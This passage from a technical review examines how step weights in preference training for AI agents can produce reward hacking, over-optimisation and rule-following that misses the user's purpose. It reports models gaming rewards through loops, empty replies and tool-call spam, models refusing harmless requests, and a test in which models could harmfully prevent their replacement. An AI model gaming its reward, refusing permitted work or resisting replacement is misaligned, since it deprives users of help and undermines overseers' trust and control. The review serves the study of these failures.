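The gains are similarly confounded. Decay starts at the beginning of the prompt, so after a 100-token prompt the first token of the answer already has a weight of only 0.13. This lowers β for the entire answer as well as favouring its early tokens, so ordinary DPO with a lower β is the fairer comparison. The table shows win rates for Gemma2-9B, including three other ways of reducing the weights.

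| Weights | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Length-controlled (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, β = 0.1 | 47.0 | 53.4 | 56.7 |
| Equal, β = 0.01 | 54.5 | 57.1 | 65.2 |
| γ^t (D²PO) | 57.2 | 59.7 | 66.4 |
| 1/t^γ | 56.8 | 57.7 | 71.2 |
| Straight line down to zero | 48.3 | 54.5 | 59.4 |
| Equal at first, then zero | 48.6 | 54.7 | 57.4 |

On Arena-Hard, lowering β accounts for 8.5 of the 9.7 points that D²PO gains over DPO with β = 0.1. Across four models, including one with 27 billion parameters, D²PO still beat DPO with the lower β by 1.5 to 4.8 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but on Arena-Hard it ranged from 1.3 points worse to 2.1 points better. Starting the decay at the answer instead of the prompt gave smaller gains, which also suggests that the overall size of the weights matters.

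According to the paper's text, the last two schedules in the table fall below DPO. They are below DPO at β = 0.01 but slightly above DPO at β = 0.1, the value used in the D²PO runs. The 1/t^γ schedule had the highest Arena-Hard score and produced longer answers. If its γ is close to 1, its weight at token 500 is about 0.002, roughly fifty times D²PO's, so the results don't show that late tokens should have almost no weight.

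Four people also compared Gemma2-9B's answers after D²PO and after DPO, with the order varied so that it didn't reveal the method. Counting ties as half a win, D²PO's win rate was 67 percent in 200 comparisons on AlpacaEval and 69 percent on Arena-Hard. This makes it less likely that the gains come only from the automated judge's biases, but it doesn't separate the effect of the decay from that of the lower β.

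### When the decisive mistake comes late

All these tests used answers to single prompts, where a good opening often leads to a good answer overall. But an agent can do everything right until its last few steps. For example, a coding agent might find and fix a bug, then delete the user's data while cleaning up.

With γ = 0.98, the weight is 0.13 at token 100 and 0.00004 at token 500. Suppose the two trajectories are identical until the deletion at token 500. The shared tokens cancel and only the relevant ones remain, but the initial gradient on the first of these is about 24,000 times smaller than under equal weights, so the agent learns almost nothing from the pair. If the trajectories also differ in some trivial way near the beginning, such as which file the agent opens first, training instead attributes nearly all of the preference to that difference.

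Reading the weights as an uneven penalty doesn't help much, because it describes a policy that would take far longer to reach than anyone trains. Under this reading, the agent faces almost no penalty for departing from the reference at token 500, so in principle the policy could change a great deal there.

The same γ reduces late weights much less when t counts steps instead of tokens. With γ = 0.98 and 64 steps, a mistake in the last step counts 0.28 times as much as one in the first. A designer who copies γ = 0.98 from a chat experiment therefore needs to know whether t counts steps or tokens. A final weight of 0.28 can still produce the wrong ranking, as 0.25 did in the train example.

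### Weights derived for multi-turn agents

Shi and colleagues' method, DMPO, avoids the leftover values differently. Its penalty applies to visits to situation–action pairs, so the reward for a pair is β times the log ratio of how often the two policies visit it, plus a constant shared by all pairs, with no situation values in the formula. Longer trajectories would still collect the constant more often, but the length normalisation removes this difference.

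Normalising also makes the loss compare discounted averages per step instead of totals. In the YouTube example with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at the end of seven steps counts as 0.10, and a reward of 0.9 at the end of five steps counts as 0.14. The shorter trajectory would still score higher without discounting, with an average of 0.18 against 0.14. So a user who prefers the longer, more private trajectory would seem to be judging it by something other than its reward.

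The ideal policy in the derivation may also be impossible to achieve. In the train example, booking the direct train earns the reward and searching for it earns nothing, so the policy would book direct trains much more often without a matching increase in searches. But an agent can't book direct trains more often than it finds them. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal solution may be out of reach for language agents and describe their loss as a good approximation.

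The experiments comparing DMPO with DPO trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a simulated shop (WebShop), science experiments in a text world (ScienceWorld) and household tasks (ALFWorld). Expert attempts were the preferred trajectories, and the models' own attempts were the rejected ones. When the rejected attempts included repeated actions and meaningless words, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, usually by less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference favored DPO, with which one model scored 0.474 on familiar household tasks, compared with 0.433 with DMPO.

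After the noisy attempts were filtered out, DMPO scored 0.724 on familiar science tasks, against 0.685 for ETO, which alternates between exploration and DPO. DMPO's lead was less than 0.01 on unfamiliar science tasks and on the shopping tasks.

In the shop, a smaller γ worked best with noisy rejected attempts and a larger one with clean attempts. Shi and colleagues explain that a smaller γ gives less weight to late steps, where the noise does the most damage. This is plausible if the weights include the factor γ^t, which their derivation produces but their printed formula omits. With the factor and γ = 0.1, the second of ten steps has a weight of 0.1. Without it, even the last step has a weight of 0.9, and lowering γ makes the weights more equal. If their code follows the printed formula, a smaller γ increased the weight of late steps, contrary to their explanation.

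The experiments also don't include a run with length normalisation and equal weights, so we can't tell how much the weights contribute. DPO got rapidly worse as the noisy rejected attempts became longer, while DMPO held up, which Shi and colleagues attribute to length normalisation.

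## How agents exploit weighted steps

Uneven weights can rank the wrong trajectory first, and training then pushes the agent towards it. If the agent's score on the training measure improves while its behaviour gets worse by the intended preference, this is proxy gaming, which most of the literature calls reward hacking. The agent doesn't need to plan to cheat, because training strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including some that is useless or harmful.

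### When an agent can game a reward

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a proxy, the reward that the agent trains on, with the true reward, which corresponds here to the intended preference. Write J(π) for the total reward that a policy π earns on average. The two rewards are "hackable" if some pair of policies π and π′ satisfies

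J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

An agent can exploit the score if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the score but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the score never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that chooses which rooms to clean out of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose these are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, but the designer counts each as 1. A set of rooms with a higher score is still always worth more, so the error is harmless. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher than cleaning only the kitchen (2 against 1), even though it is worth less (2.5 against 3).

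A step weight can distort preferences if it is too large. Suppose a house has three rooms, each worth 1 to clean, and the designer multiplies the attic's reward by w. For any w up to 2, no set of rooms scores higher than a set that is worth more. Above 2, cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth half as much.

That tolerance disappears if the robot may act at random. With w = 1.1, always cleaning just the attic earns a proxy reward of 1.1 and a true reward of 1. Always cleaning the bedroom, and the kitchen one time in twenty, earns 1.05 on both. Skalse and colleagues proved that once random policies are included, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. Hacking remains possible even among only the policies with nearly the best proxy score, or only those that rarely act at random. Potential-based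 shaping is unhackable because it preserves the order of policies, but few weights on a category of action preserve that order.

The test is very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A reward can be hackable without leading to any gaming. In the example with w = 1.1, a robot with time to clean all three rooms does so under either reward, and the weight matters only if the robot has to choose between rooms. The definition also counts excellent behaviour that scores badly, which training is unlikely to find.

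*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this definition too restrictive and proposes another, for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Gaming then means that the best policy by the proxy does worse than the reference policy did, or, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes it,

J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π_ref)

The meal example from the discussion of shaping shows how much the newer definition allows. The delivery website was worth 3 to the user and the restaurant's app 4, but doubling the privacy reward made the agent choose the website. Suppose the reference agent abandons half its orders, which are then worth 0, and splits the rest equally between the website and the app, for an average of 1.75. After training, the agent always uses the website and earns 3. Under the newer definition nothing has gone wrong, because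 the agent has improved, but the doubled weight still leaves the user with 1 less on every order than the app would give.

### Rewards that an agent can collect again

The best-known early failures all involve a reward that the agent could earn repeatedly. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for heading towards a goal but did not penalise it for heading away, so it rode in circles and collected the reward on every lap. Ng and colleagues describe a football-playing robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stay next to it and vibrate, touching it again and again. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a later agent that earned points in a boat-racing game for collecting items along the course. It circled a small area, picking up the same items, and never finished the race.

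A step weight can make an agent gain reward from an existing loop that would otherwise lose it reward. Suppose a phone agent gets 0.1 for refusing a permission, and reopening the screen to refuse again carries a time penalty of 0.15. Each repeat lowers its total reward by 0.05. If the designer doubles the reward for refusals, each repeat raises the total by 0.05, and the agent gets the most reward by repeating the loop until its time runs out.

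### Nine faulty rewards

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied gaming more systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and judged the results by the true reward. The environments are the Atari game Riverraid, insulin treatment for a patient with diabetes, a highway shared by self-driving cars and human drivers, and an epidemic modelled on Austin, Texas, in which a policymaker sets social-distancing rules.

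They sorted the faults into three classes. A misweighting measures the right things but gets their relative importance wrong. An ontological error substitutes a different quantity for the intended one. A scope error measures the right kind of thing over too narrow a domain. In the table, "misaligned" means that the true reward dropped, and "sudden" means that it dropped sharply at some network size as behaviour changed qualitatively.

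| Environment | Faulty reward | Class | Misaligned | Sudden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalty for health costs too small | Misweighting | No | No |
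| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

They mainly measured capability by the size of the agent's network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. Larger networks typically scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. For example, when the reward used average speed instead of commuting time, small networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic there. Large networks stopped those cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway no longer had to brake, but the people on the ramp were stuck.

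In the epidemic task, larger networks imposed restrictions before signs of infection were visible. This kept hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, but the reward didn't account for the political damage. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used so much insulin that treatment cost more overall. Greater capability did help in Riverraid with a penalty for shooting, where more capable agents shot less, survived longer and scored more game points, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

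In most of these cases, gaming occurred even though the faulty and true rewards had a clear positive correlation, so a designer can't rule it out by checking that the two usually agree.

One of the four misweightings counts as misaligned, compared with four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or too narrow a domain. This is weak evidence that wrong weights cause misalignment less often than the other two errors, because there are only nine cases. If the five misaligned cases were spread at random among the nine, at most one would be a misweighting about one time in six.

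The table's marks may also understate the harm from misweighting. The Riverraid agent with too little weight on smooth movement improved on both rewards at first, but with longer training its score kept rising while the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues still list the case as not misaligned, apparently because the list reflects network size. For a separate exercise in detecting bad policies, one of them labelled agents as acceptable or problematic. The problematic agents made up 7 of 10 in one traffic misweighting and 9 of 12 in the other, though the table marks only one of these rewards as misaligned. Those labels compare agents with one another, so they are weak evidence of how bad any of them was.

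### What kind of error a category weight makes

Weighting a category of actions misweights it if the underlying rewards are already right. For example, if the reward for refusing tracking already equals what the refusal is worth to the user, doubling it only overstates the refusal's importance.

Usually, though, the weighted category is itself a proxy. For example, the user wants apps to learn less about them, but the designer counts refusals. Counting refusals instead of what apps learn is an ontological error, and a list that covers permission screens but ignores form fields adds an error of scope. The weight multiplies both of these existing errors.

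A designer can tell the two apart by asking whether any weight would fix the problem. In the meal example, a weight below 4/3 does. In the food-delivery case, no positive weight on refusals helps, because the reward doesn't account for the home address that the app stores. Most privacy rules of this kind probably belong with the rewards that went wrong four times out of five, rather than with the milder misweightings.

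### Sums of step scores

Language models can also exploit step rewards, even when the rewards come from a model trained on human judgments. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, on human judgments of steps in mathematical reasoning. They then used the scores to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 problems.

The usual approach credits a step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to around 30. The model had learned to write steps that sounded like thinking, which scored well, and to avoid the steps that solved the problem, where it might make a mistake.

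Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the minimum. Suppose two introductory steps score 0.9 each and a wrong calculation scores −0.5. The sum is 1.3, and another introductory step raises it to 2.2. The minimum is −0.5 with or without the extra step, so padding earns nothing. In practice they get close to the minimum by weighting the scores:

r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i / T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j / T)

With T = 0.1, nearly all the weight goes to the worst step. These uneven weights come from the scores of the particular solution, not from a rule about which kinds of step matter.

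Training with the minimum step score stayed stable for more than 200 updates and reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from rewarding only correct final answers. But the model still found ways to game the reward. At around update 270, process scores rose and the share of correct answers fell sharply as the model began giving empty or irrelevant replies, such as "Thank you". The reward model scored these replies highly because its score for a step doesn't depend on whether more steps follow. In another variant, the comparison baseline penalised solutions with many steps, and the model put everything into one very long step. Taking the minimum removes the reward for adding steps, but the model can still avoid a low score by leaving steps out.

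Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this collapse and raised the average to 53.3. Most of the lead over rewarding answers alone comes from one contest, AMC23, where the score went from 60 to 82.5 percent, a difference of nine questions out of 40. The combination also scored higher with the two other models, but by smaller margins, so the benefit is probably real but less than 5 points.

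Training can go wrong quickly even when answers are checked. In a run with doubled process rewards, the model started producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Cheng and colleagues report the first signs at update 361 and the collapse at update 365.

### Rewards written by a language model

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write reward functions for small puzzle worlds in which an agent has to find keys, open doors and reach a goal. One function gave 0.02 for each step forward, so fifty steps added up to 1, about as much as the reward for finishing the puzzle. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5 percent of the time.

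Wang and colleagues also let the model revise its reward after short test runs, with warnings about common mistakes. The table shows average success rates over ten runs, including those for rewards that people designed and tuned.

| Task | No added reward (%) | Written once (%) | Revised (%) | Human design (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey, larger version | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
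| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

The human-designed rewards in the last column are the closest to hand-set weights. They made the larger DoorKey puzzle trivial when it had been nearly impossible, but in FourRooms the agent did better with no added reward. Bonuses seem to help most when a task has clear stages that the agent would rarely complete by chance, such as picking up a key and then opening a door. FourRooms has one goal and no such stages.

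The benefit of revision is less certain than it appears in the table. When Wang and colleagues used the same warnings for one-shot and revised rewards, none of six comparisons across three language models and two tasks remained significant after correction for multiple testing. Their automatic check for gaming, which is triggered by high reward with low success, also raised false alarms. In a small rerun of KeyCorridor, success was 71 percent with the check and 100 percent without it.

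### Agents that overuse tools

Many recent agents can search the web or call other software, and designers often want to encourage this. Doing so can lead to what *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls "tool-call hacking".

*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer chemistry questions with software tools, under a reward that gave credit for each required call and neither rewarded nor penalized any other. The questions needed 3.15 calls on average, but the agent made 18.33, half of them repeats, and in 97 percent of attempts it reached the call limit without producing an answer. Each extra call gave the agent another chance of making a required one, without a penalty if it missed. Once the reward also depended on the share of calls that were required, the average fell to between 3.06 and 3.16, and the agent always finished.

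Another remedy is to pay for tool use only when the answer is good. *LexiHorizon* (2026) does this for a search agent with the bonus

bonus = min(0.005 · N, 0.15) · R_acc

where N is the number of tool calls and R_acc the reward for accuracy. A wrong answer earns no bonus, and the bonus stops growing after 30 calls. Since it adds at most 15 percent, a weaker answer with many searches can overtake a better one with none only if its accuracy reward is at least 87 percent as high. Among equally good answers, though, 30 calls still score more than three, unless the separate penalty for repetition catches them.

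*OpenReward* (2025), which trains a model to judge long answers with the help of tools, likewise rewards tool use only if the final judgment is correct. The model searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and too little when only the judgment was rewarded. The condition also matters for a reward that discourages searching. When *SlimSearcher* (2026) removed it from an efficiency reward, the agent answered immediately, with only 0.07 rounds of tool calls per question. Its accuracy on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, was 0.136, compared with around 0.65 for versions that made about 25 rounds of calls.

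Excess tool use doesn't prove that a bonus caused it. According to *LightSearcher* (2025), agents trained mainly for accuracy already search too much. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), an agent rewarded only for accurate answers collapsed into spamming its tools, and extra rewards prevented the collapse. This seems to conflict with the advice of Yang and colleagues, who regard every added reward as one more thing to exploit and sparse rewards as harder to game. However, of four changes to the reward's structure in *What Broke & Why*, the most harmful was replacing an adaptive condition on the extra rewards with a constant one, which fixed their weight in advance.

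### Training on fixed pairs

All these agents trained online, on scores for their own new attempts, so an exploit only has to turn up by chance a few times before training makes it common.

Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of pairs and never scores new attempts. If no trajectory in the data reopens a permission screen to refuse again, the loss doesn't reward doing so, however large the weight on refusals. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) makes the same point about chatbots. In its experiments, an online method that trained against a reward model heavily exploited that model and performed worse than DPO. TIPO also trains on fixed pairs, so its mixed results on privacy can't come from an agent searching for loopholes in the scores.

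Fixed pairs can amplify a pattern they already contain. If the preferred trajectories refuse more permissions than the rejected ones, including some the task needs, a high weight on refusals strengthens unnecessary refusals along with useful ones. Length is the familiar example in chatbots, where people often prefer longer answers and models trained with DPO keep writing longer ones after quality has stopped improving.

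### Over-optimisation in DPO

A model trained with DPO can also game its objective by fitting the preferences better while its answers get worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) measured this on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using DPO and two related losses, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β each. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human ones.

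Quality first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With a low β, which lets the policy move far, most of the largest models were at their best after a quarter of the data and got worse during the rest of a single pass. The smallest model deteriorated soonest. The largest model trained with IPO, which aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever-growing one, showed little or no decline. Win rates roughly followed

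R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference. The curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

A developer could easily miss the peak, because neither the training loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was closely related to summary quality. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline, so the models were not exploiting length alone.

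Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the loss, which compares only the two items in a pair and does not constrain how probability is spread over the others. Suppose that on the tracking screen the reference policy refuses with probability 0.2, accepts with 0.7 and closes the browser with 0.1. After training, it refuses with probability 0.1, accepts with 0.1 and closes the browser with 0.8. Refusing has become half as likely and accepting one-seventh as likely, so with β = 0.5 the margin is 0.63 and the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.43. The agent now usually closes the browser, an action that appears in no training pair. In a small artificial task with one preference pair, all three losses moved probability to trajectories outside the data while both trajectories in the pair became less likely.

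Training on fixed pairs doesn't involve searching for new exploits, but it can still shift the agent towards behaviour that appears in none of the pairs. The claim that fixed pairs can only amplify what is in them is therefore too strong. A step weight doesn't prevent this shift, since it only multiplies the same comparison.

Likelihood displacement occurs when both items in a pair become less likely. Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes it as a common form of over-optimisation that can lead to harmful behaviour. The paper attributes it to the lack of any constraint on the total probability that the learned reward implies, and finds that unlikely tokens dominate the gradient. Rafailov and colleagues found that some displacement accompanied improvement and that quality suffered only beyond a certain point. Some displacement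 is unsurprising because the reference model has usually just trained on the preferred answers, so almost any move away from it makes them less likely.

None of these experiments used step weights. But small inside weights on routine steps act like a low β over most of the trajectory, and quality peaked early when β was low.

The protection against deliberate search also depends on the pairs staying fixed. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes online versions of DPO, which sample and label new answers from the model during training. This reduces displacement because the model gets feedback on its current behavior. But if a hand-written score supplies the labels for an agent's new attempts, an attempt in which the agent happens to refuse the same permission twice can win the comparison, and the next round of training then starts from a model trained to favor that attempt.

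## Following the rule instead of the preference

An agent can also go wrong without exploiting anything. Suppose every label in the training data is right, every weight is on a step that mattered, and the agent learns to pick the preferred trajectory every time. It may still have learned "refuse permissions" when the designer meant "don't give apps data they have no use for". The two rules lead to the same choices on the training tasks, but on other tasks the agent may refuse a permission even when the app needs the data. This is rule-tracking, which means following the action category named in a rule even where that category no longer serves the rule's purpose.

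In proxy gaming, the agent scores well on a measure that ranks a worse trajectory above a better one, as when it refuses the same permission twenty times to collect the reward. Rule-tracking can develop even under a measure that ranked every training trajectory correctly, and it causes errors only in situations that training left out. For example, the agent might refuse a permission once in an app that can't work without it. A designer who watches for suspiciously high scores might catch gaming but miss rule-tracking, because rule-tracking doesn't make the training scores look odd.

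### Three tests

To detect rule-tracking, a designer needs one task where following the rule and serving its purpose require different actions, and a second where they require the same action. All three tests below use a privacy-first phone user, so without the second task, an agent with no regard for privacy would pass.

**The favoured action defeats the user's purpose.** The user asks for walking directions to a clinic from their current location, and the map app requests access to that location. An agent that has learned the preference grants access only while the app is in use. A rule-tracking agent refuses, so the map has no starting point. In the companion task, a torch app asks for the location, and the agent should refuse. The map task is also worth running for a utility-first user, to distinguish an agent that follows the rule from one that can't get directions for anyone.

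Lin and colleagues describe privacy-sensitive users as "granting only necessary permissions". Their abstract shortens this to "refusing permissions". The short version is much easier to score, since nobody has to work out which permissions the task needs, but it fails in the map app.

**The same purpose requires an action the rule does not list.** The user wants a dental appointment, and the booking form has an optional box for date of birth. The agent has no permission request to refuse and no tracker to disable, so nothing on the designer's list applies, but a privacy-first user would want the box left empty. In the companion task, the clinic requires the date of birth, so the agent should fill it in.

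The phone benchmark of Tang and colleagues contains similar tasks. One form puts an optional date of birth between two required fields, another puts an optional insurance number right after the insurer's required name, and a "Priority Scheduling" box is for a phone number the agent has already given. The simulated user grants every permission request, so the privacy score depends only on what the agent requests and types. Tang and colleagues attribute the models' habit of filling in optional details to over-helpfulness, and the habit alone isn't evidence of rule-tracking. An agent that reliably refused unnecessary permissions but still filled in optional fields would be better evidence.

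**The user's stated wish conflicts with the rule.** The user asks the agent to book a train and stay logged in, because they want to change the seat tonight. The designer's list favours logging out. The agent books the train whether or not it logs out, so a measure of task success would not detect the mistake of logging out. In the companion case, the user asks for the same booking without asking to stay logged in, and logging out is right. The request to stay logged in has to come from the user, since an agent that stays logged in because of instructions on a web page has a different problem.

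### Why a higher weight does not help

If refusing a permission served the user's privacy in every training example, the data fit "refuse" and "refuse what the app doesn't need" equally well. A small model shows what a step weight does in this case. Let the margin in favour of refusing be

z = 2u + v · r

where r is 1 if the app has no need for the data and −1 if it does. Training adjusts u, which measures how much the agent favours refusing as such, and v, which measures how much it attends to need. Both start at zero. The 2 is there on the assumption that the agent can recognise a refusal more easily than it can work out what an app needs.

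If r is 1 throughout training, the gradient on u is always twice the gradient on v, so u stays at twice v. When the training margin reaches 2, u is 0.8 and v is 0.4. In the map app, where r is −1, the margin for refusing is then 1.6 − 0.4 = 1.2. With β = 0.5, training has multiplied the odds of refusing the map by 11. A larger weight outside the loss multiplies both gradients by the same number, so u and v grow faster but u is still twice v. At a training margin of 4, the odds of refusing the map have been multiplied by 121.

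Here, what the agent learns depends on which feature it picks up more easily, not on the designer's weight. If we replace the 2 with 1, the map margin is zero. With ½, it is negative, so the agent learns to grant the permission.

Adding examples from map apps, labelled in favour of granting access, changes this. A margin of 2 for the torch and −2 for the map requires u = 0 and v = 2, so the agent must drop its general preference for refusing and base its choice on whether the app needs access. If such examples are rare, say one in a hundred, giving them extra weight can help because the agent learns from them sooner.

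A category weight can also discard such examples. If refusing scores higher than granting in every app, TIPO's clipping drops these examples from the preference stage until someone adds the exception to the scores.

### The coin at the end of the level

Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation, and they first demonstrated it in video games. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. Rule-tracking is the special case in which it pursues a category the designer defined.

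The standard example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end. They did this less often when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin.

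The contrast doesn't have to cover every case. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, spreading coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The contrast may not need labels either. The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) first trained on 100,000 ordinary levels, then kept learning on levels with a moved coin and no information about reward, and it went for the coin.

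In the 2023 experiment, the coin was worth 1 instead of 10, and the standard agent still misgeneralised, as one would expect when a task's only reward is made larger or smaller.

The CoinRun agents learned from scratch, using rewards rather than preference pairs, and without step weights. A language model already knows a good deal about maps and why they need a location, so it may favour the right explanation before it sees any preference pairs. CoinRun shows that the failure can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would happen in a phone agent.

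### Needless refusal

Safety training has a similar effect on language models. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then also refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a Python process (*Discern Truth from Falsehood*, 2026). The models have partly learned to refuse requests because they sound dangerous, rather than because answering would help someone do harm. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation much like the one drawn from the small model above. Harmful training requests also contain harmless wording, and the model learns to refuse in response to both the harmful and the harmless wording.

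Measurements before and after training suggest that the training is responsible. In *UpSafe°C* (2025), outright refusals rose after ordinary safety fine-tuning, from 26.2 to 39.9 percent on difficult but harmless prompts and from 2.9 to 12.2 percent on a second set of harmless prompts.

Refusing harmless requests might be acceptable if it made models safer. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) compared 21 open models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (r = −0.03). With only 21 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41. The individual cases are more persuasive. Airavata refused 40.7 percent of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B did each less than 1 percent of the time. Llama-3-8B treated a user's statement that they were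 proud to be Jewish as a request for something discriminatory.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the test with a stated wish. Campbell and colleagues collected 2,390 legitimate requests from students defending computer networks in an official competition and looked at how three models from 2024 had responded. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2 percent of the others. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which the student mentioned being authorised, against 11.6 percent of those without the mention. Students may have mentioned it more often when the request was riskier, so Campbell and colleagues also retried those requests with the mention removed, and refusals fell to 13.7 percent. Their overall figures imply that well under 200 requests mentioned authorisation, so the drop is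 roughly ten refusals.

A model can't verify a claim of authorisation, and attackers make such claims too, so some wariness is reasonable. But a model that weighed the claim sensibly would at worst ignore it. A model that refuses more often because someone says they have permission seems to have learned to associate such claims with harmful requests. The association depends on more than particular words. A classifier that used only the presence of attack terms and authorisation claims predicted refusals barely better than chance, while one that used a numerical summary of the whole prompt did well.

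This evidence is only indirectly relevant to step weights. The models learned from whole answers and declined requests from users, whereas the phone agent declines requests from apps on a user's behalf. In both cases, though, a recognisable kind of situation almost always comes with the same response in the data.

### Teaching the reason

If the data don't contain the contrast, a designer can try to supply the reason directly. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B on identical chats expressing preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The chats fit either value, so the documents determined which one each copy learned. The first copy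 then favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second leaned pro-American on political questions.

Another experiment compared three versions of a document with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second added the reasons for them, and the third instead added more detailed subrules, at the same length as the second. The trained models were then tested in charge of a company's email, which contained evidence that they might be replaced and gave them a way to prevent it by doing harm. Adding either reasons or subrules made harmful behaviour less common and reduced reasoning that twisted the model's own safety policies to justify harm.

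| Document | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 (%) | Policy misuse, Qwen3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20 | 6 |
| Rules and subrules | 12 | 2 |
| Rules and reasons | 2 | 0 |

So more detailed rules help, but less than reasons do on this measure. For the phone agent, a subrule might be "allow location access when the task is navigation". It would fix the map app but not change how the agent handles the date-of-birth box.

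Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, found a larger difference at Anthropic. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant turning down an unethical shortcut, its misconduct rate in similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the assistant in the transcripts took the same actions but also talked through its values, the rate fell to about 3 percent. The researchers gave the model extra instructions for writing these transcripts, so the answers may have been better in other ways too. Still, a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant only advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. Copying actions can't easily explain this result, because the assistant in those conversations wasn't in the situation being tested.

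Kim and Kim (*Refuse without Refusal*, 2026) applied the idea to needless refusal. They split each refusal in a safety dataset into a stock apology and an explanation of what was wrong with the request, then trained base models on different versions of these refusals. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B, after this training, complied with two sets of harmful requests and with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

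| Training answers | Harmless, XSTest (%) | Harmful, AdvBench (%) | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology, then explanation | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| Apology only | 48 | 3 | 2 |
| Explanation, then apology | 60 | 2 | 4 |
| Explanation only | 71 | 2 | 6 |
| Explanation that names the action | 80 | 4 | 5 |
| Explanation in general terms | 66 | 3 | 2 |

The reasons given in the answers can't explain the whole effect. Moving the apology to the end raised compliance with harmless requests by 21 points without changing the information in the answers, and adding an explanation after an opening apology gave worse results than the apology alone. Much of the damage evidently comes from learning to open with a stock phrase, which should concern anyone whose weights favour the first tokens of an answer. The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because both contain an explanation. Being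 specific about the problem raised compliance with harmless requests by 14 points, though compliance with harmful requests also rose slightly. The same comparison showed a similar pattern with Mistral-7B, the other model Kim and Kim report in detail.

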